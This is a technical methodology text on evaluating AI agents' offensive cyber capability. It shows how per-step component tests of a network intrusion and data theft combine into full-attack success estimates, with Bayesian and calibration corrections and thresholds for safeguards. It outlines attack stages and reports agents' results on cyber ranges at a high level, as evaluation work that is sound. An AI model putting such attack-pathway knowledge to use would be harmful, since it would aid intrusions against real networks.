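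Agents also found real flaws that were not on the researchers' list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI. The automatic scoring gave no credit for these, or for exploiting the same kind of flaw as a listed one at a different address in the application. These rules are reasonable for comparing models on fixed tasks, but a prediction based on the scores would count some successful break-ins as failures.

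Agents may also skip steps or do them in a different order. Højmark and colleagues blame the fixed order of their milestones for estimates that were too low. On a network, an agent that finds a password during step two might use it to reach the target records before it has mapped the network, which is step three. The milestone data would then show a failure at step three in a run that succeeded.

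Finally, a full run may allow retries that the component tests did not. Retries tend to succeed less often than first attempts, because the tasks that fail the first time are usually harder. When Jiang and colleagues gave their agent 100 more turns on the 77 chains where its own execution had failed, it completed 14, or 18 per cent. With a diagnosis of what had gone wrong, it completed 31, or 40 per cent. An evaluator who allows for retries should therefore measure how often they succeed instead of assuming the first-attempt rate.

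### Steps that succeed together

Two steps that each succeed half the time can both succeed in 50 per cent of full runs, although the product rule predicts 25 per cent. This happens if the model chooses an approach at the start of each attempt, and that approach works for both steps half the time and fails at both the other half.

For two steps with success rates p and q, the chance of passing both is

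pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

where ρ is the correlation between the two results. With p and q both equal to one half, this becomes 0.25 + 0.25ρ. A correlation of 0.2 gives a success rate of 30 per cent, and a perfect correlation gives 50. The correlation can also be negative. If a run has a fixed token budget, the runs that work hardest to pass step one may have too few tokens left for step two, and the product is then too high.

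Differences between targets can make success on different steps strongly correlated without any change in the model's behaviour. Suppose a model passes each of five steps 90 per cent of the time on the easy half of the test networks and 30 per cent of the time on the hard half. Its average rate is 60 per cent at every step, and multiplying the five averages predicts success in 8 per cent of runs. The model actually succeeds in 59 per cent of runs on the easy networks and almost none on the hard ones, or 30 per cent overall. The evaluator can avoid this error by calculating a product for each network and averaging the products.

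Refusals have a similar effect. When Claude Opus 4.7 declined to continue in 12 attempts at attacking networks, Liu and colleagues excluded those attempts from its success rate. If they had counted them as failures, each refusal would have failed every later step of that attempt. Component tests would instead spread the refusals over separate attempts at separate steps, so multiplying the steps' success rates would count the same tendency to refuse several times.

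The prediction also depends on where the prepared states come from. In the two-step example, if the evaluator writes the prepared state, the model chooses its approach again and passes step two half the time. If the evaluator continues from the model's own successful attempts at step one, as Højmark and colleagues did, the model keeps the approach that worked and always passes step two. The product of the pass rates is then 50 per cent, which is correct. This works only if the shared cause carries over into the saved attempt.

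### The same models on single stages and whole chains

Measuring the gap directly requires testing the same models on separate stages and on the complete operation. Liu and colleagues test six models on two stages, breaking into web applications and spreading through a company's network from an exposed machine. GPT-5.5 had the highest average success rate on both, with 16.1 per cent on the first and 31.7 per cent on the second. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 14.6 and 15.0 per cent. The main results do not include a success rate for an attack that combines the two stages, so they do not show how much success the models would lose in joining them.

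Multiplying the two rates would not fill this gap. For GPT-5.5 the product is about 5 per cent, but the first rate is a share of all the listed vulnerabilities, and the attacker may need only one. The second stage also overlaps with the first, because the agent starts with only the address of an entry machine and has to break into that machine.

Jiang and colleagues come closer to the necessary comparison. They record whether each run takes over the first machine, the first two or all three, so the scores at different depths come from the same runs. The models were told the layout, the flaws and the credentials. The table compares the results with a simple prediction that a model passes all three steps as often as it passes the first. This prediction uses the published first-step rates but is not part of the paper. All figures are percentages.

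| Model | Took the first machine | Predicted for all three | Took all three | Runs that finished after taking the first machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8 | 40.2 | 55.7 | 75.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8 | 24.8 | 41.2 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8 | 19.3 | 36.2 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3 | 8.7 | 23.5 | 53.0 |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise the last column, where between 24.5 and 47 per cent of the runs that took the first machine did not complete the attack. They call this a sustained-compromise gap. But each machine has its own flaw to exploit, so some runs would fail at the later machines even from a clean start. The gap therefore does not measure how much harder the attacks become when combined. All four models took all three machines more often than the simple prediction implies.

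The higher success rates may have arisen because the later flaws were easier than the first, because some networks suit a model better at every step, or because the model refuses or gives up early in some runs and works well throughout the others. Jiang and colleagues say that separating the difficulty of later steps from the difficulty of keeping track of a long attack would require runs that start from a standard foothold, which they did not make. Such runs at the second and third machines would give component rates to compare directly with the full chains they already have.

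### Whether component tests overstate or understate the danger

Some researchers expect component tests to overstate what a model can do, because models do worse when they have to join the steps. Others expect the tests to understate it, because models can find routes that the evaluator did not test. There is evidence for both.

Irregular's observation that models often pass separate tasks but cannot sequence them supports the first view, although its draft gives no figures. Kirgis and colleagues' two projects support it for open-ended research. The clearest measurements come from the software benchmarks that Peng and colleagues describe, where agents did far worse when they built on their own earlier code than when they started from a correct copy. Jiang and colleagues' chains also support it, but part of the loss came from exploits that could not work together, which a better model would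 not necessarily fix.

The evidence for understatement comes mostly from work in which the final result is easy to check. Fixed-order estimates were below the final-answer success rates in every case on Højmark and colleagues' tasks. The same happened with GPT-5.5 on the software workflows of *APIFlow-Bench*, although lenient grading probably contributed. Agents found flaws outside Liu and colleagues' list, which shows that alternative routes exist on realistic targets, but not how often they would complete an attack that had failed on the planned route. AISI's range results and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cannot settle the question because neither had a matched component battery.

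Feedback may explain some of the difference. On a network, an agent usually learns at once whether a password works, and can try something else if it doesn't. A flaw in a program or a research design may stay hidden until much later, when other work depends on it. If this explanation is right, component tests would tend to overstate success on pathways where errors stay hidden, and understate it where the agent gets quick feedback and has several routes. None of these studies tested this by varying the feedback while keeping the pathway the same.

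An evaluator should not lower every component-based prediction to allow for the difficulty of combining components, or raise every prediction, because either adjustment would be arbitrary. On Højmark and colleagues' tasks, lowering the predictions would have made every milestone estimate less accurate when only the final answer counted.

### Finding the cause

The milestone records show which step to investigate first. Suppose the evaluator makes 40 full runs of the theft. Of these, 36 pass step one, 29 pass step two, 20 pass step three, 5 pass step four and 4 complete the theft, which is few enough to reject the predicted 36 per cent. The rates for the other steps are close to the component results. At step four, reaching the machine that holds the records, the model passed nine of ten component tests but only 5 of the 20 full runs that got that far. If the two rates were equal, chance would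 produce a gap this large in this direction about once in 900 cases.

The evaluator then restarts step four from the prepared state used in the component test and from the state the agent had reached by itself at the end of step three in each full run. The evaluator saved that second state during the run, including the condition of the network, the agent's notes and its conversation so far. In both cases, the agent should have the token budget that a full run typically has left at that point.

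- If the model passes often from the prepared state and seldom from its own, the cause is something it brings with it from the earlier steps.
- If it passes seldom from both, the original component test probably gave it more help or more tokens than a full run does.
- If it passes often from both, the saved state may lack something that affected the original run, such as a fault in the environment.

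In the example, the model passes 18 of 20 attempts from the prepared state and 5 of 20 from its own. The evaluator can look for the cause of this gap by changing one part of the saved state at a time. Clearing the conversation but keeping the notes and the network leaves the result at 5 of 20. Replacing the agent's map of the network with the evaluator's map raises it to 17 of 20. The problem therefore comes from step three, although the runs stop at step four.

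Replacing whole steps with correct solutions is a way to check this on the full pathway. The evaluator lets the agent work as usual, except that one step is already complete when the agent reaches it. If the map is the only problem, these are the success rates to expect:

| Step replaced with a correct solution | Full runs that succeed (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 1. Find a way in | 11 |
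| 2. Take control of a machine | 12 |
| 3. Map the network | 52 |
| 4. Reach the machine with the records | 40 |
| 5. Copy the records out | 13 |

Replacing step four helps because the agent no longer needs the map. Replacing step three with a perfect map raises the success rate from 10 to 52 per cent, which is more than the step's own failures can explain. If those failures were the only problem, the rate would rise to only about 14 per cent. The larger rise shows that many of the maps that passed the check were not good enough for the next step. About 20 runs per replacement would be enough to detect this effect, but far too few to distinguish 11 per cent from 13.

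Liu and colleagues used a similar method, giving agents successive hints. Telling agents which addresses in a web application were vulnerable raised their success rates by up to 21.8 percentage points, while adding the type of vulnerability helped less and less consistently. Finding the weak points was therefore a major bottleneck. On the company networks, a map helped several agents only a little, but naming specific weaknesses and giving other hints raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent. Each level includes the hints from earlier levels, so this method does not isolate each step as completely as the replacements in the theft would.

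Replacing one step at a time can miss a combination of problems. If the agent has a bad map and has also forgotten a password, correcting only one of these may change nothing, so the evaluator has to correct both in the same run. Replacing a step can also remove useful information. An agent given a finished map never explores the network, so it may miss a password it would have found while mapping.

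An evaluator can read the transcripts to find what the agent did wrong, then check whether any component task covers it. In the example, the evaluator reads the 20 runs that reached step four and finds that in 15 of them the agent had mapped only what it could see from the first machine and had not checked for other parts of the network. The battery tests whether a model can draw a map, but not whether it notices that a map is incomplete. The evaluator adds a component task that starts with an incomplete map, and the model finds and fills the gap in 2 of 20 attempts.

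The new prediction for step four combines the two kinds of run. A quarter of the runs have a complete map, and the model repairs the map in a tenth of the others, so about a third of the runs have a usable one. With a usable map, the model passes step four 90 per cent of the time, so the predicted rate is 29 per cent for the step and 12 per cent for the whole theft. The 12 per cent is close to the observed 10 per cent, but the share of incomplete maps came from the same 40 runs, so the evaluator needs new full runs to test the revised prediction.

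Different readers may explain the same transcript differently. Kirgis and colleagues published their logs for one project but still disagreed on whether the agents lacked creativity, showed poor judgement or had locked onto an early idea. A new component task helps settle such disagreements, because each explanation should imply a different result. For example, an agent that had only locked onto an early idea should do better if restarted without its earlier notes, whereas one that lacks judgement should make the same mistakes.

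Jiang and colleagues already use part of this procedure to build their networks. Their diagnostic agent reads the record of a failed run and classifies the failure as a fault in the environment, a mistake by the attacking agent, a conflict between steps, or unresolved. An evaluator could use the same categories when checking predictions, and should keep the unresolved category because assigning a cause to every failure would make some of the explanations wrong.

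When full runs do better than predicted, there is no failing step to replace, so the procedure is different. Suppose 26 of the 40 runs succeed. The evaluator looks for successful runs in which the agent skipped a milestone, changed the order or retried a step, then removes these advantages one at a time. Closing a shortcut shows how much it contributed, and ending each run at its first failed step shows the effect of retries. If the success rate stays well above the predicted 36 per cent after both changes, successes on different steps may be correlated. In that case, the model should pass the later steps more often in full runs than in the component tests, and more often from its own saved states than from the evaluator's.

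If a prediction is too low because successes are correlated, adding another component task would not correct it. Before making the next prediction, the evaluator would have to remeasure the later steps from states the model reached by itself or calculate a separate product for each network.

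## Correcting the estimate after a mismatch

An evaluator who knows why the full runs disagreed with the prediction can correct it by changing the pathway model or by adjusting the estimate numerically. If the component tests missed a step, or the AI found a route the evaluator had not listed, the evaluator has to change the pathway model first. A numerical adjustment should cover only the gap that remains.

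### Changing the model of the pathway

In the example where 4 of 40 full runs succeeded, adding a step for repairing incomplete maps lowered the predicted success rate for the theft from 36 to 12 per cent. Instead of adding a step, the evaluator could have multiplied 0.36 by 0.28 to get 10 per cent.

These two corrections give different answers once something about the runs changes. Suppose a better prompt makes the model look for missing parts of the network, so that it repairs the map in 18 of 20 component tests instead of 2. The prediction with the added step rises to 34 per cent, but the multiplied figure stays at 10 per cent because it doesn't depend on how well the model repairs maps.

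How the evaluator adds a step depends on where the step falls in the attack. If either of two techniques would complete the new step, Murray and colleagues use one rule for an attacker who can try both and another for one who has to choose. An agent with a small token budget may have to choose, so the right rule can depend on the budget. Murray and colleagues also treat each tactic as a success or failure, which they acknowledge ignores partial results, such as incomplete information about a network. That simplification would hide the main problem in the theft.

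An evaluator can overdo the repair, because almost any failed run can be explained by adding another step, and enough added steps can match any observed success rate. Each new step should therefore have its own component task that measures its success rate separately, as in the map repair. If nobody can write such a task, the evaluator should account for the loss in the numerical correction.

### The integration factor

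Now take a case in which the evaluator looked for missing steps and found none, and the model succeeded in one full run out of ten against the same prediction of 0.36. The integration factor is the observed success rate divided by the prediction:

0.10 / 0.36 = 0.28

The theft has five steps, with four hand-offs between them. If the same share of runs succeeds at each hand-off, that share is the fourth root of 0.28, or about 0.73.

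The integration factor is less precise than it looks. The exact 95 per cent interval for one success in ten runs is 0.3 to 45 per cent, and dividing both ends by the predicted 0.36 gives a factor between 0.01 and 1.24. The ten runs are therefore compatible with an agent that almost always fails to join the steps and with one that does slightly better than predicted. This interval treats 0.36 as exact. The formula of Peng and colleagues includes the error from ten component attempts per step and gives a range of roughly 0.04 to 2, although the approximation is poor for a single success.

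If all ten runs fail, the factor is zero, so every corrected prediction is zero too. That is a good reason not to use the raw factor on small samples.

Evaluators also have to choose the form of the correction, because the same ten runs can imply very different corrections for other tasks. If the battery predicts 0.90 for the same model on an easier network, multiplying by the integration factor gives 0.25. Evaluators could instead treat the original mismatch as a shift in log-odds of −1.62, from −0.58 for the prediction to −2.20 for the observed rate, which lowers 0.90 to 0.64. Both methods reproduce the observed rate for the theft exactly, so one success in ten runs is not evidence for either over the other. For predictions near zero, the choice makes little difference.

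How the integration factor changes with pathway length depends on where the loss occurs. A pathway with eight hand-offs would have a factor of 0.08 if the loss occurs at every hand-off, but still 0.28 if it comes from something that happens once per run, such as the agent losing its notes. A log-odds shift has the advantage of never producing a probability above one, whereas multiplying a prediction of 0.90 by an integration factor of 1.24 gives 1.12.

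### Updating the prediction with full runs

Bayesian updating avoids the worst of these problems by treating the prediction as if it were the result of some earlier full runs. An evaluator who gives the prediction a weight of ten runs acts as though ten runs had already produced 3.6 successes. With one success in ten real runs, the total is 4.6 successes in 20, and the corrected estimate is 0.23. With a weight of fifty, it is 19 successes in 60, or 0.32. In general, for a weight of w and s successes in n runs, the estimate is

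(0.36w + s) / (w + n)

The table shows the corrected estimate after ten full runs.

| Weight given to the prediction | No successes | One success | Three successes | Six successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 runs | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 10 runs | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 50 runs | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

With a weight of ten and one success, the update also gives a 95 per cent probability that the true rate lies between about 0.08 and 0.43.

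When the full runs disagree with the component-based prediction, the corrected estimate depends a good deal on the weight given to the prediction, so evaluators need a reason for choosing that weight. The number of component attempts sets an upper limit on it. With ten attempts at each step of the theft and uniform priors, the product of the step rates is about as uncertain as a success rate measured in 22 full runs. With 100 attempts at each step, the equivalent is about 160 runs. These figures are upper limits because they assume the product rule holds, which the full runs are meant to test.

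A better guide to the prediction's weight is how far component-based predictions have missed in the past. A weight of ten runs implies that the true rate typically differs from a prediction of 0.36 by about 14 percentage points, and a weight of fifty implies about 7. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the typical gap (the root mean square over the ten tasks) was 19 points when only the final answer counted, which corresponds to a weight of about five runs. When the agent had to pass every milestone in order, the gap was 4 points, which corresponds to about 120 runs. The component tests and full runs were the same in both cases, so the right weight depends heavily on whether the agent can succeed by another route. An attacker cares only about the final result, so the smaller weight seems a more sensible starting point for a network attack. Both weights are uncertain, though, because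 they come from only ten short, harmless tasks.

An evaluator who can't decide how far to trust the prediction can use a mixed prior. It puts half of the probability on the view that the prediction is good, with a weight of fifty, and half on the view that it is worthless, so that every success rate is equally likely. The estimate then stays close to the prediction when the runs roughly agree with it and moves far from it when they don't. The mixed prior starts at 0.43, because the second view has an average of 0.5. After three successes in ten runs it gives 0.35, the same as the weight of fifty alone. After ten failures it gives 0.12, compared with 0.30 for the weight of fifty alone.

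The evaluator should fix the weight before the full runs. Otherwise, a developer could pick ten or fifty afterwards, depending on which corrected figure it preferred.

### Many component tests and few system tests

Reliability engineers have worked on this kind of problem for decades, because it is impractical to fire hundreds of missiles to measure how often they work. In 1988, Martz, Waller and Fickas published a Bayesian procedure for systems whose parts must all work. *The reliability of a series system of repairable subsystems* (Hulting and Robinson, 1994) describes the procedure as accepting pass/fail data from components, subsystems or the whole system.

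For the theft, such a procedure would turn the component results into a distribution for the probability that the whole theft succeeds. With uniform priors and ten attempts per step, that distribution has a mean of 0.26 and, as calculated above, the weight of 22 full runs. One success in ten full runs then lowers the estimate to 0.21. The weight follows from the data, so nobody has to choose it.

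Later methods place fewer restrictions on the data and on the structure of the system. In *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment*, Wilson, Graves and colleagues (2006) simulate a system of three ageing components, with 200 pass/fail tests of one component, lifetimes for another, wear measurements and lifetimes for the third, and 75 tests of the whole system. They multiply the priors by the probability of each set of data given the component reliabilities, then sample from the result. In *Maximum Likelihood Reliability Estimation from Subsystem and Full-System Tests*, Maranzano and Spall (2024) combine subsystem and full-system tests without priors, and apply their method to an aircraft-missile system and a reactor's coolant injection system.

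One technique in the review by Wilson and colleagues suits full runs particularly well. Engineers often know that a system failed but not which part was responsible, so for each test they record the parts known to have worked, the parts known to have failed, and a group in which at least one part failed. If steps one and two of a failed theft succeeded, and either step three or step four went wrong, the probability of that record is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9), or 0.27. An evaluator can therefore use runs with ambiguous transcripts without guessing at the cause of failure.

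If the full runs record only success or failure, evaluators could use a simple Monte Carlo algorithm that Botts (2024) describes in *Bayesian Statistics*. It estimates a system's reliability from system-level results when the model is made of subcomponents. For the theft, a simulation could draw five step rates from their distributions, simulate ten runs, and keep the draw only if exactly one run succeeded. The step rates in the kept draws are consistent with both the step-level evidence and the full runs. Botts adds that many modern systems never fail in testing, which is one reason for using Bayesian methods. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often have a similar problem because the model never succeeds.

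All of these methods rely on knowing how the parts combine. IDA (2013), an American defence research institute, multiplies component reliabilities in an illustration about missile interceptors, and calls their independence a simplifying assumption. An engineer can see from drawings which parts depend on which, but an evaluator has a list of steps that an agent may reorder or skip.

More attempts at each step reduce the influence of the full runs on the estimate, even though the extra attempts only measure the steps more accurately and provide no evidence that the steps combine as the product rule assumes. With 100 attempts per step instead of ten, the component data for the theft have a mean of 0.35 and a weight of about 160 runs, so one success in ten full runs lowers the estimate only to 0.33. The method also doesn't account for failures that arise from combining the steps, so it fits a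 shortfall by lowering the estimated success rates of the steps themselves.

### A discrepancy term

Scientists who check computer simulations against experiments can represent errors in a model's structure with a discrepancy term. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) considers simulations with unknown settings that have to be estimated for each application. According to the textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity*, their framework treats the real process as the simulation's output at its best settings plus the discrepancy term, which represents what the simulation would get wrong even with ideal settings.

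The component-based prediction can take the place of the simulation, with the step rates as its settings. For a pathway x, an evaluator could write

log-odds of full-run success on x = log-odds of the prediction for x + δ(x)

where δ(x) is the discrepancy. An integration factor is a single number for a single pathway. A discrepancy can vary from one pathway to another, and the variation tells the evaluator how far to trust a correction on a pathway that nobody has validated.

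Suppose validation runs on five pathways gave log-odds discrepancies of −1.6, −1.2, −0.9, −0.6 and −0.2, each from enough runs that chance error is negligible. Applying the average, −0.9, to a sixth pathway with a prediction of 0.36 gives a corrected estimate of 0.19, but the spread among the five means that the 95 per cent range runs from about 0.04 to 0.54. Only full runs on the sixth pathway, or a better explanation of why the five discrepancies differ, could narrow that range; more component attempts would not.

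The weakness of the approach is that either the settings or the discrepancy can explain the same mismatch. If the theft succeeds in 4 of 40 runs, the evaluator could lower the success rate of step four from 0.9 to 0.25 and leave the discrepancy at zero, or keep 0.9 and set the discrepancy to −1.62 in log-odds. Both versions give 10 per cent. On a network where step four is unnecessary, however, the first predicts a success rate of 40 per cent and the second 12 per cent.

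*Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) discusses how the framework can give unreasonable estimates of a model's settings but is more robust when predicting the physical result. Evaluators should likewise use a discrepancy fitted to final outcomes to predict final outcomes. They need the milestone records to decide which step to protect, because the discrepancy doesn't show where the pathway is vulnerable.

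### SOLVE+ and the cost of orchestration

SOLVE+, the difficulty scale for attack scenarios from Irregular, has an explicit term for holding an operation together. Scores usually run from 0 to 10. Evaluators combine the n step scores s₁ to sₙ and add a fifth of the scenario's orchestration score:

SOLVE+ = ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1)) + orchestration / 5

Because the formula adds exponentials, the hardest step has the most influence on the combined score. Combining scores of 3.0 and 1.9 gives 3.2, and combining two scores of 3.0 gives 3.7. Subtracting n − 1 means that steps with a score of zero add nothing. The orchestration score covers planning, dependencies between phases, and the range of tools the operation needs. It can add at most two points, and for a short chain of related tasks it adds a few tenths.

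Irregular's worked example is a published ten-step imitation of APT29, a hacking group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step, moving to a second computer with stolen credentials, scores 3.4, and the whole scenario scores 5.4. Of the 2-point difference, 0.84 comes from the scenario's orchestration score of 4.2, and the other 1.2 or so comes from combining the steps. Every step is rated "easy", which a newcomer to security research could manage, but the whole scenario is rated "medium" and calls for an experienced researcher.

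The orchestration term is part of a scale that describes difficulty for people, from newcomers to experts, and is not an integration factor. Irregular chose human difficulty because it considers difficulty for AI models a less established concept. Evaluators assign the scores before any model attempts the evaluation. Irregular calls the scale subjective, though it provides reference descriptions for each score and requires a colleague to review the scores. It calls the two-point cap its current best estimate, based on its own data. It also considered putting orchestration into the sum of exponentials with everything else, which would have given orchestration much less influence in scenarios that already have a harder step.

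The two approaches could still be combined. With full runs on enough scenarios, evaluators could check whether the discrepancy grows with the orchestration score. If it does, they could use the score to make a reasoned first correction for a pathway that has no validation runs. If a model's discrepancy were as large on short chains as on long operations, a scale based on human difficulty would not suit that model. Irregular does not publish such a comparison.

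### Correcting an average over many pathways

A developer who wants to know how well a model does across a whole class of attacks may have component-based predictions for dozens of pathways but full runs for only a few. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) introduced a method for this kind of situation. The method averages a large number of predictions, measures their average error on a small sample of cases with known answers, and subtracts that error.

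In a hypothetical evaluation, 40 pathways have an average predicted success rate of 0.30. The evaluator validates eight of them with ten full runs each, and the observed rates average 0.12 lower than the predictions for those eight. The corrected average for all 40 pathways is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18.

The precision depends on how consistent the errors are. If the eight differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95 per cent interval around 0.18 is about 0.05 to 0.31. If an evaluator ignored the predictions and averaged the eight observed rates, and those rates had a standard deviation of 0.25, the interval would extend 0.21 in each direction instead of 0.13. The predictions help only if they are related to the outcomes, because subtracting unrelated predictions adds noise.

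The calculation works only if the eight validated pathways are representative of the other 32. Suppose the battery predicts 0.75 for ten of the pathways, where the true rate is 0.45, and 0.15 for the other thirty, where the true rate is 0.09. The average prediction is 0.30 and the average true rate is 0.18, as in the example above. Now suppose the evaluator validates eight of the ten pathways with high predictions, a natural choice because they are the most worrying. The average error on those eight is 0.30, and subtracting it from the average prediction gives a corrected estimate of zero for all 40. If the evaluator instead validated eight of the other thirty, the average error would be 0.06 and the corrected estimate would be 0.24.

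Choosing the eight at random removes this bias on average, but a single draw can still be unrepresentative, and about 8 per cent of random samples would include none of the ten high-scoring pathways. A better method is to draw six at random from the ten and two at random from the thirty, then weight each group's average error by its share of the 40 pathways. That gives 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.06 = 0.12, which is correct, whereas the plain average of the same eight errors would be 0.24. The evaluator can therefore deliberately choose more of the high-scoring pathways, as long as they know the probability of choosing each pathway and weight the errors accordingly.

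Evaluators will often validate the pathways that already have a range, so the probability of selecting each pathway is unknown. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar problem with manufactured items, some of which inspectors had picked at random and some for other reasons. The analysts added a bias term to their model and estimated it along with the other parameters. The data did not show whether the bias was positive or negative, but the combined analysis was still more precise than one based on the random sample alone. Wilson and colleagues recommend modelling the selection mechanism directly if it is understood. An evaluator with eight ranges chosen for convenience has no random sample to compare them with, and should report the errors for those eight without extending them to the other pathways.

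A corrected average also gives little information about any one pathway. Subtracting 0.12 from each prediction in the example would give 0.63 where the true rate is 0.45, and 0.03 where it is 0.09. A developer whose capability threshold depends on a single pathway needs validation runs on that pathway.

### When a downward correction hides a capability

Evaluators can use the same arithmetic to raise or lower a prediction, but the evidence for lowering one is usually weaker. A failed run may only reflect poor elicitation or bad luck, whereas a successful run shows that the model can complete the pathway, if the evaluator has ruled out a scoring error or a leaked solution.

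Correcting the estimate too far downward is the more dangerous error, because a developer may then release the model without safeguards, and no one may recheck the estimate until the next evaluation.

Suppose a developer has decided to apply stronger safeguards if a model's success rate on the theft exceeds 0.25. The predicted rate of 0.36 is above that threshold. After one success in ten runs, the estimate with a weight of ten falls to 0.23, which is below it, but the same calculation still gives a probability of about 38 per cent that the true rate is above 0.25. If the developer considers a missed capability ten times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard, it should apply the safeguards whenever that probability exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. By that standard, ten failures in ten runs would not be enough to waive the safeguards, and it would take about 15 failures in a row.

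An upper bound makes this uncertainty visible. For one success in ten, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate is 0.39, higher than the prediction that the runs seemed to contradict. The evaluator should report the upper bound, and not only the corrected estimate, in three situations:

- The full runs produced no successes or very few.
- A decision depends on the model being below some level of capability.
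- Nobody has found the cause of the shortfall, or the cause is something that better elicitation might fix.

A report should give the uncorrected prediction alongside the corrected estimate and its upper limit, for example "predicted 0.36, one success in ten runs, corrected estimate 0.23, upper limit 0.39". A reader who sees only "0.23" cannot know that the component tests suggested a more capable model, and cannot redo the correction with a different prior weight. If later elicitation removes the bottleneck, the uncorrected prediction will also be the better guide to what the model can do.

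Evaluators should say what kind of bound they report. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues distinguish between a credible bound, which is a quantile of a Bayesian distribution and depends on the prior, and a confidence bound, which limits how often the procedure is wrong whatever the true rate is. A credible bound based on a low component-based prediction can look reassuring mainly because the prior was low. For a decision about safeguards, a confidence bound from the full runs alone is a useful check because it does not use the component results. They also warn that a rule needs its own calibration if it was chosen after seeing the results, or if it allows a few successes when the original design allowed none. Their framework lets an evaluator call a case "unresolved" rather than "safe" or "unsafe", and "unresolved" is often the right description of ten failed runs.

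The bound must also account for the number of attempts an attacker could make. If all ten runs fail, the upper limit on the chance of success is 26 per cent per run. At that rate, an attacker making five independent attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

A downward correction is easier to defend when the evaluator knows that something in the pathway caused the mismatch. If the target network requires a step that the model fails in component tests with good elicitation, the lower estimate applies to that network, and the evaluator can show the evidence for it. If the only evidence is several unexplained failures, a developer can still use the corrected estimate to decide which pathway to investigate next, but should not use it to remove a safeguard.

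## When validation runs have to be repeated

A correction describes how one model did on a pathway with one set of tools and one token budget. Developers change the model, tools and budget, sometimes within weeks. The component battery will show if a new model passes the separate steps more often. The new model's performance may also drop less when it has to join the steps together, which the battery does not measure.

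### Better steps and better hand-offs

For the five-step theft, the component battery predicted a success rate of 0.36, but one full run in ten succeeded, so the integration factor was 0.28. If the developer then trains a new model with component rates of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.9, the product of those rates is 0.62, and multiplying it by the old factor gives a corrected estimate of 0.17.

That estimate assumes that the new model is as bad at hand-offs as the old one. If the old model's loss was spread evenly, it lost about 27 per cent of its runs at each of the four hand-offs. If the new model loses half that share at each hand-off, the factor rises to 0.55 and the estimate to 0.34. If the whole loss came from a single fault that the new model doesn't have, such as the agent losing its notes, the estimate is 0.62. If the capability threshold is 0.25, the new model is below it with the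 old correction and above it with the other two estimates.

Ten new full runs would often be too few to show that the old correction is wrong. To reject a success rate of 0.17 at the usual 5 per cent level, the evaluator would need at least five successes in ten, and a model with a true success rate of 0.34 would reach five only 23 per cent of the time. With 40 runs, the evaluator would detect the error about three times in four.

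A new model can also be worse at part of the pathway. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set. The average score can therefore rise while the success rate on an essential step falls, so evaluators should compare the old and new models step by step.

A correction made by adding a step to the pathway stays valid longer than an integration factor, because the evaluator can test a new model on that step's component task. An integration factor can't be re-measured with a component task, so it is the first part of an estimate to become outdated.

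### Two checkpoints of the same model

In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate network range, in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the checkpoint AISI had described a month earlier. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", the industrial control systems range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that later versions of one model can meaningfully change its estimates, and that a jump in capability doesn't always come with a new release. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, partners also received the newer checkpoint, so AISI's first results no longer described the version partners had.

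The results on "The Last Ones" are weak evidence of a change by themselves. By Fisher's exact test, two checkpoints with the same true success rate would differ by at least three successes, in either direction, about 37 per cent of the time. The "Cooling Tower" results strengthen the evidence considerably. If the earlier checkpoint also failed ten attempts there (AISI's usual number), and the successes on both ranges are added together, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, about 7 per cent of the time. This suggests a change but does not meet the conventional 5 per cent threshold.

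Step counts also help, because they record how far each failed run got. The earlier checkpoint, which averaged 22 steps on "The Last Ones", was still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint's average had levelled off at a high value before that limit. They judged this by the gain from doubling the budget from 50 to 100 million tokens, which was less than a tenth of a step. The newer checkpoint's failed runs may therefore have met an obstacle that more tokens would not remove. AISI is less sure that the limit no longer matters, and expects recent models to improve further with larger budgets.

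These results don't show whether the newer checkpoint improved at individual steps or at joining them, because AISI has no set of component tests matched to either range. Its existing narrow tasks are unlikely to distinguish the two, since Mythos Preview already solved all six of the longest ones on every attempt.

A matched battery could have had the same problem. Suppose both checkpoints had passed all ten attempts at each of five groups of steps. With uniform priors, the prediction would be 0.65 for both. Three successes in ten for the earlier checkpoint would give an integration factor of 0.46, and the corrected prediction for the newer one would be 0.30, half of the 0.60 that AISI observed.

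### More tokens for an unchanged model

A correction can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because the result of a full run depends heavily on the token budget. AISI found that no model it tested could complete "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 20 million would have recorded only failures for Mythos Preview, and an integration factor of zero.

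Long pathways are especially sensitive to the token budget. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any observed agent used to solve the task. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. On this trend, a pathway 40 times as long as one of its steps would need between 13 and 40 times as many tokens. If both had the same limit, full runs would be far more likely to run out of tokens. The trend is only a rough guide, because individual tasks vary widely around it and AISI has tested it only in cybersecurity and software.

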